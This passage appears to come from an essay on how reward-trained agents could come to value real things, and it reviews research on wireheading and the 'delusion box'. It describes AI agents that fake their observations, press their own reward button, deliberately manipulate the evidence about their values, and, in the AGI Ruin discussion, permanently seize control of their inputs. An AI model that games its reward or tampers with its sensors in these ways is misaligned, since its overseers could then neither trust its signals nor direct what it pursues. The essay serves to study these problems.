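The computer scientists Ring and Orseau studied an abstract version of the goggles in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave imaginary agents a "delusion box" that lets them control their own inputs. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a function $d$. When the environment produces an observation $o_e$, the agent receives $d(o_e)$ instead.

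They considered four kinds of agent. One maximizes reward, one tries to reach a goal defined by its observations, one tries to predict its next observation, and one seeks knowledge, which they define as a preference for histories that the agent considers improbable. They argue that all except the knowledge-seeker will use the box. The knowledge-seeker has little use for the box because it already knows what it would see there.

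The argument about the reward-maximizer depends on how likely it thinks the box is to exist. The box gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $r$ be the average reward without it, which is less than 1, and let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. Looking for the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $rP + (1 - P)$. If $r$ is 0.6, looking for the box is worth more once $P$ exceeds about 0.71, and the agent can raise $P$ as close to 1 as it likes by exploring. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau wrote them in a formal style.

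Ring and Orseau's agent weighs every possible future by its predicted reward, including futures it has never experienced. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* is about learners that do not do this. Certain algorithms are proven to find the policy with the most reward, but Turner points out that a person who learned by such an algorithm would become a drug addict if drugs were rewarding enough, even if the only supply was on the other side of the world. The proof only holds if the learner tries everything, and a real agent that did so would soon die. So reward does not strengthen actions that lead to a delusion box the learner has never tried.

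This protection depends on the learner's ignorance, so one accident can end it. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can model the effects of pressing it. He compares this to keeping cocaine away from a baby until the child is old enough to understand addiction.

Hibbard proposes an agent that could know all about the box and still leave it alone. Its utility comes from a model of the world that it learns. If $h$ is everything the agent has observed and done, $q$ is its learned model and $z$ is a possible history of the model's hidden states, the utility is

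$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

This has the same form as the value of a belief state, but here a designer specifies in advance what counts as good, while the mice learned it from sugar water. Hibbard gives his dogs as an example. They are out of sight, but he infers that they are resting in the kitchen and judges from his model that they are reasonably happy. A film deceives his eyes, but he treats it as make-believe, so it doesn't change what he thinks about the dogs.

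He illustrates the proposal with a world of three hidden bits that follow a fixed sequence, except that one of them flips unexpectedly 1% of the time. The agent can see two of the bits and earns utility only by matching the third. It can also replace what it sees with anything it chooses. As long as it leaves its observations alone, it can always work out the third bit, because that bit copies one the agent saw a step earlier. If it replaces them, the unseen flips accumulate. His rules imply that its best guess is then right about 95% of the time after 10 steps, 66% after 100 and barely more than half the time after several hundred. Hibbard proves that the agent won't choose to delude itself.

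The proof works because this agent needs accurate observations, and Hibbard acknowledges that the need disappears in a perfectly predictable world. An agent that cares about a hidden variable has no reason to seek deception, but it may have no reason to avoid it either, just as the child who already has the juice loses nothing by putting on the goggles.

Hibbard also acknowledges that he demonstrates his result with examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The agent must match the designer's specification to something in its learned model, and that model may contain nothing that fits. Caring about the world also doesn't help an agent whose model is badly wrong. He imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair.

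### What reward can pick out

Hibbard's agent cares about a hidden variable because its designer wrote that variable into its utility function. Nobody does this for a baby, so value transfer can make the baby care about juice only if reward depends on juice itself rather than on the things that usually come with it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the designer's side of this difficulty in *Environmental goals*, an entry on the reference website Arbital. You want a machine to put an apricot on a plate, and someone presses a reward button whenever they see one there. The reward matches your goal only as long as the machine can get it only by putting a real apricot on the plate. A more capable machine might make cheap fake apricots, press the button itself or alter the button's signal.

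Yudkowsky proposes an experiment to study this. Early in training, a limit on the agent's actions would ensure that it could earn reward only by producing apricots, the designer's goal. Removing the limit would then give the agent easier ways to earn the same reward, and he expects an agent trained by current methods to switch to them. The designer would want an agent that used its new freedom to produce apricots more effectively.

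He suggests two kinds of solution. One is to find a training method that points the agent to a particular hidden cause of what it senses. The other is to penalize the agent for enough fake ways of getting reward that it learns a general rule against them. He thinks the penalties would be easier to try but might teach something narrower. For example, a child who learns never to put on goggles may have learned only a rule about goggles. A child who wants juice, by contrast, has a reason to take the goggles off if a sibling slips them on.

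Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* explains why more examples don't remove the difficulty. Suppose you teach a system to build bridges from scenes that people have labeled as bridge-building or not. If the system classifies its raw observations, it can satisfy the classifier by playing a video of a bridge in front of its own camera. You can avoid this by having it classify the states of its world model, which represents the video as a video. But because people labeled every training example, "whatever people labeled as bridge-building" fits the examples at least as well as "building a bridge" does. You can't rule out the first concept with a counterexample, because you would have to label the same scene as both positive and negative.

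The baby faces a similar ambiguity. "Whatever sets off my sugar reward" explains every reward it has had, while "juice" doesn't explain the rewards from other sweet things. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) formalizes this for a learner that treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. It divides the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion, which is whatever the learner has done to its own sensors. If utility depends only on the inner state, the learner has no incentive to delude itself. But the learner may also consider a utility function that depends only on the reward reading, and that function fits every reward it receives, whether or not its sensors are accurate.

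Such a learner can also have an incentive to manipulate its evidence. Suppose a chess program assigns probability 2/3 to losing being bad (−1) and 1/3 to losing being good (+1), with a neutral position worth 0 either way. By its current beliefs, losing scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. But the program could lose on purpose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. It would then be certain that losing is good, so the plan scores 1 by its later beliefs. The forgetting pill worked the same way, except that it changed beliefs about juice rather than about what is valuable.

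Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to actions that it doesn't expect to distort the evidence. In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward-maximizer always chose a false reading of 3, the highest possible. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with accurate sensors. The method requires the designers to know a few situations where the sensors are certainly accurate, and the proofs cover a single action followed by a single reward.

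So reward alone can't prove to a learner that juice is what matters. A TD learner changes its weights only while there is a prediction error, rather than selecting the hypothesis with the best record, so whichever feature is in place first can end up with most of the weight. Suppose a learner estimates value by adding a weight for the look of juice and a weight for the inferred presence of juice. Once both features exist, they are equally strong and always occur together, followed by a reward of 1. If one weight has reached 0.9 before the other feature exists, the remaining error is 0.1, and each weight gains half of it. The table shows how a planner with these weights would score the two options.

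| Which feature the learner had first | Weight on the look | Weight on inferred juice | Goggles | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred juice | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| The look | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner suggests, with little confidence, that an AI will learn to value thoughts about its own reward only after it has learned to value other things, such as putting trash away. The table supports this. A baby has a concept of juice long before it has a concept of its reward system, so by the time it could think about reward, juice would have taken most of the credit. But a baby sees foil before it has a concept of juice, so the same reasoning suggests that the baby would come to value the look of juice rather than juice itself. Turner's argument is therefore better at explaining why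 people don't mainly pursue reward than why they would pursue real juice.

Variety helps the juice account more than order does. A baby sees pouches from many angles and in many rooms, so juice is present every time but no single look is. Suppose there are ten equally common looks and the learner already infers juice correctly from each. If all the weights start at 0, the weight on juice changes on every occasion and the weight on each look changes only a tenth as often. Learning stops with a weight of about 0.91 on juice and 0.09 on each look. Goggles that show one of these looks are then worth 0.04, and the learner fetches the juice. Variety works only if the learner can already infer juice from all the different looks, and reward doesn't supply the concept of juice that this requires.

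### Yudkowsky and Turner on sense data

Yudkowsky draws a strong conclusion from these difficulties in item 19 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be fatal. He claims that present methods, as far as they work at all, can align an AI only with known functions of its sense data and its reward. He thinks that a powerful AI that maximized any such function would kill everyone, since it could take permanent control of its inputs. He attributes the problem to the world rather than the particular AI, because any webcam picture could come from a world that is deadly to us. Turner quotes and answers several items from the list in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*.

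Turner argues that reward is a tool that shapes how the AI thinks, not something for the AI to maximize. He thinks the AI ends up pursuing whatever the computations strengthened by reward are directed at, which can be things in the world. He adds that researchers don't know how to make a trained agent care reliably about things in the world, but they don't know how to make it care reliably about sense data or reward either.

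Turner is right that a method can fail to make an agent care about apricots without making it care about pictures of apricots. The CoinRun agents pursued neither their reward nor the coin. But Yudkowsky's complaint is that nobody can ensure that a learner cares about a chosen thing in the world. Turner doesn't claim that anyone can, and he accepts that we don't know a reliable way to give very capable AI human-compatible values. They disagree about how often learning from reward produces values about the world by default, and neither settles that by argument. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problems on his list with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that researchers are not on course to solve them in time.

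### Values about things that may not exist

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people judge plans by latent variables and not by what they will perceive. They want others to be happy, not just to look happy, and they care about strangers whose lives they will never learn about. Wentworth models a person as an agent that maximizes the expected value of a utility function whose inputs are mostly inferred things, such as trees, cars and other people. The person acts on an estimate of that utility but wants the actual utility to be high.

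This helps the juice account, because it describes a way for value to reach beyond perception. But judging plans by a latent variable isn't enough to connect a value with the outside world. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they were. This person would refuse goggles that showed smiling ghosts. Yet if there are no ghosts, the value isn't about anything outside the person. The general difficulty, which Wentworth calls the pointers problem, is working out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means.

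Some variables in a learner's model do seem to correspond to things in the world. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so anyone who examines one tree learns something about the others. An alien with a very different model could notice the same pattern. Juice is also a recurring pattern, since what a baby learns from one full pouch helps it predict the next. So the baby's concept of juice probably does pick out a real kind of thing, but it does so because of regularities in the world, not because of the reward.

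Strangers are a harder case for value transfer. No reward follows from the happiness of someone you will never meet, so TD learning can't have given value to that person's happiness directly. The value could have spread from people you know, if your model uses the same concept of happiness for everyone. On this explanation, your concern for strangers depends on how your model groups people. An observer couldn't confirm the explanation by watching your choices because, as Wentworth points out, behavior can't reveal how much someone values things their choices don't affect.

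In a comment on the post, Demski questions whether anyone needs a general rule for matching a person's concepts with the world. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have ways of dealing with this that they would defend on reflection. He thinks an AI trying to help someone should learn those ways. If the AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief, the AI could have the person's values exactly right and still make plans the person has good reason to reject.
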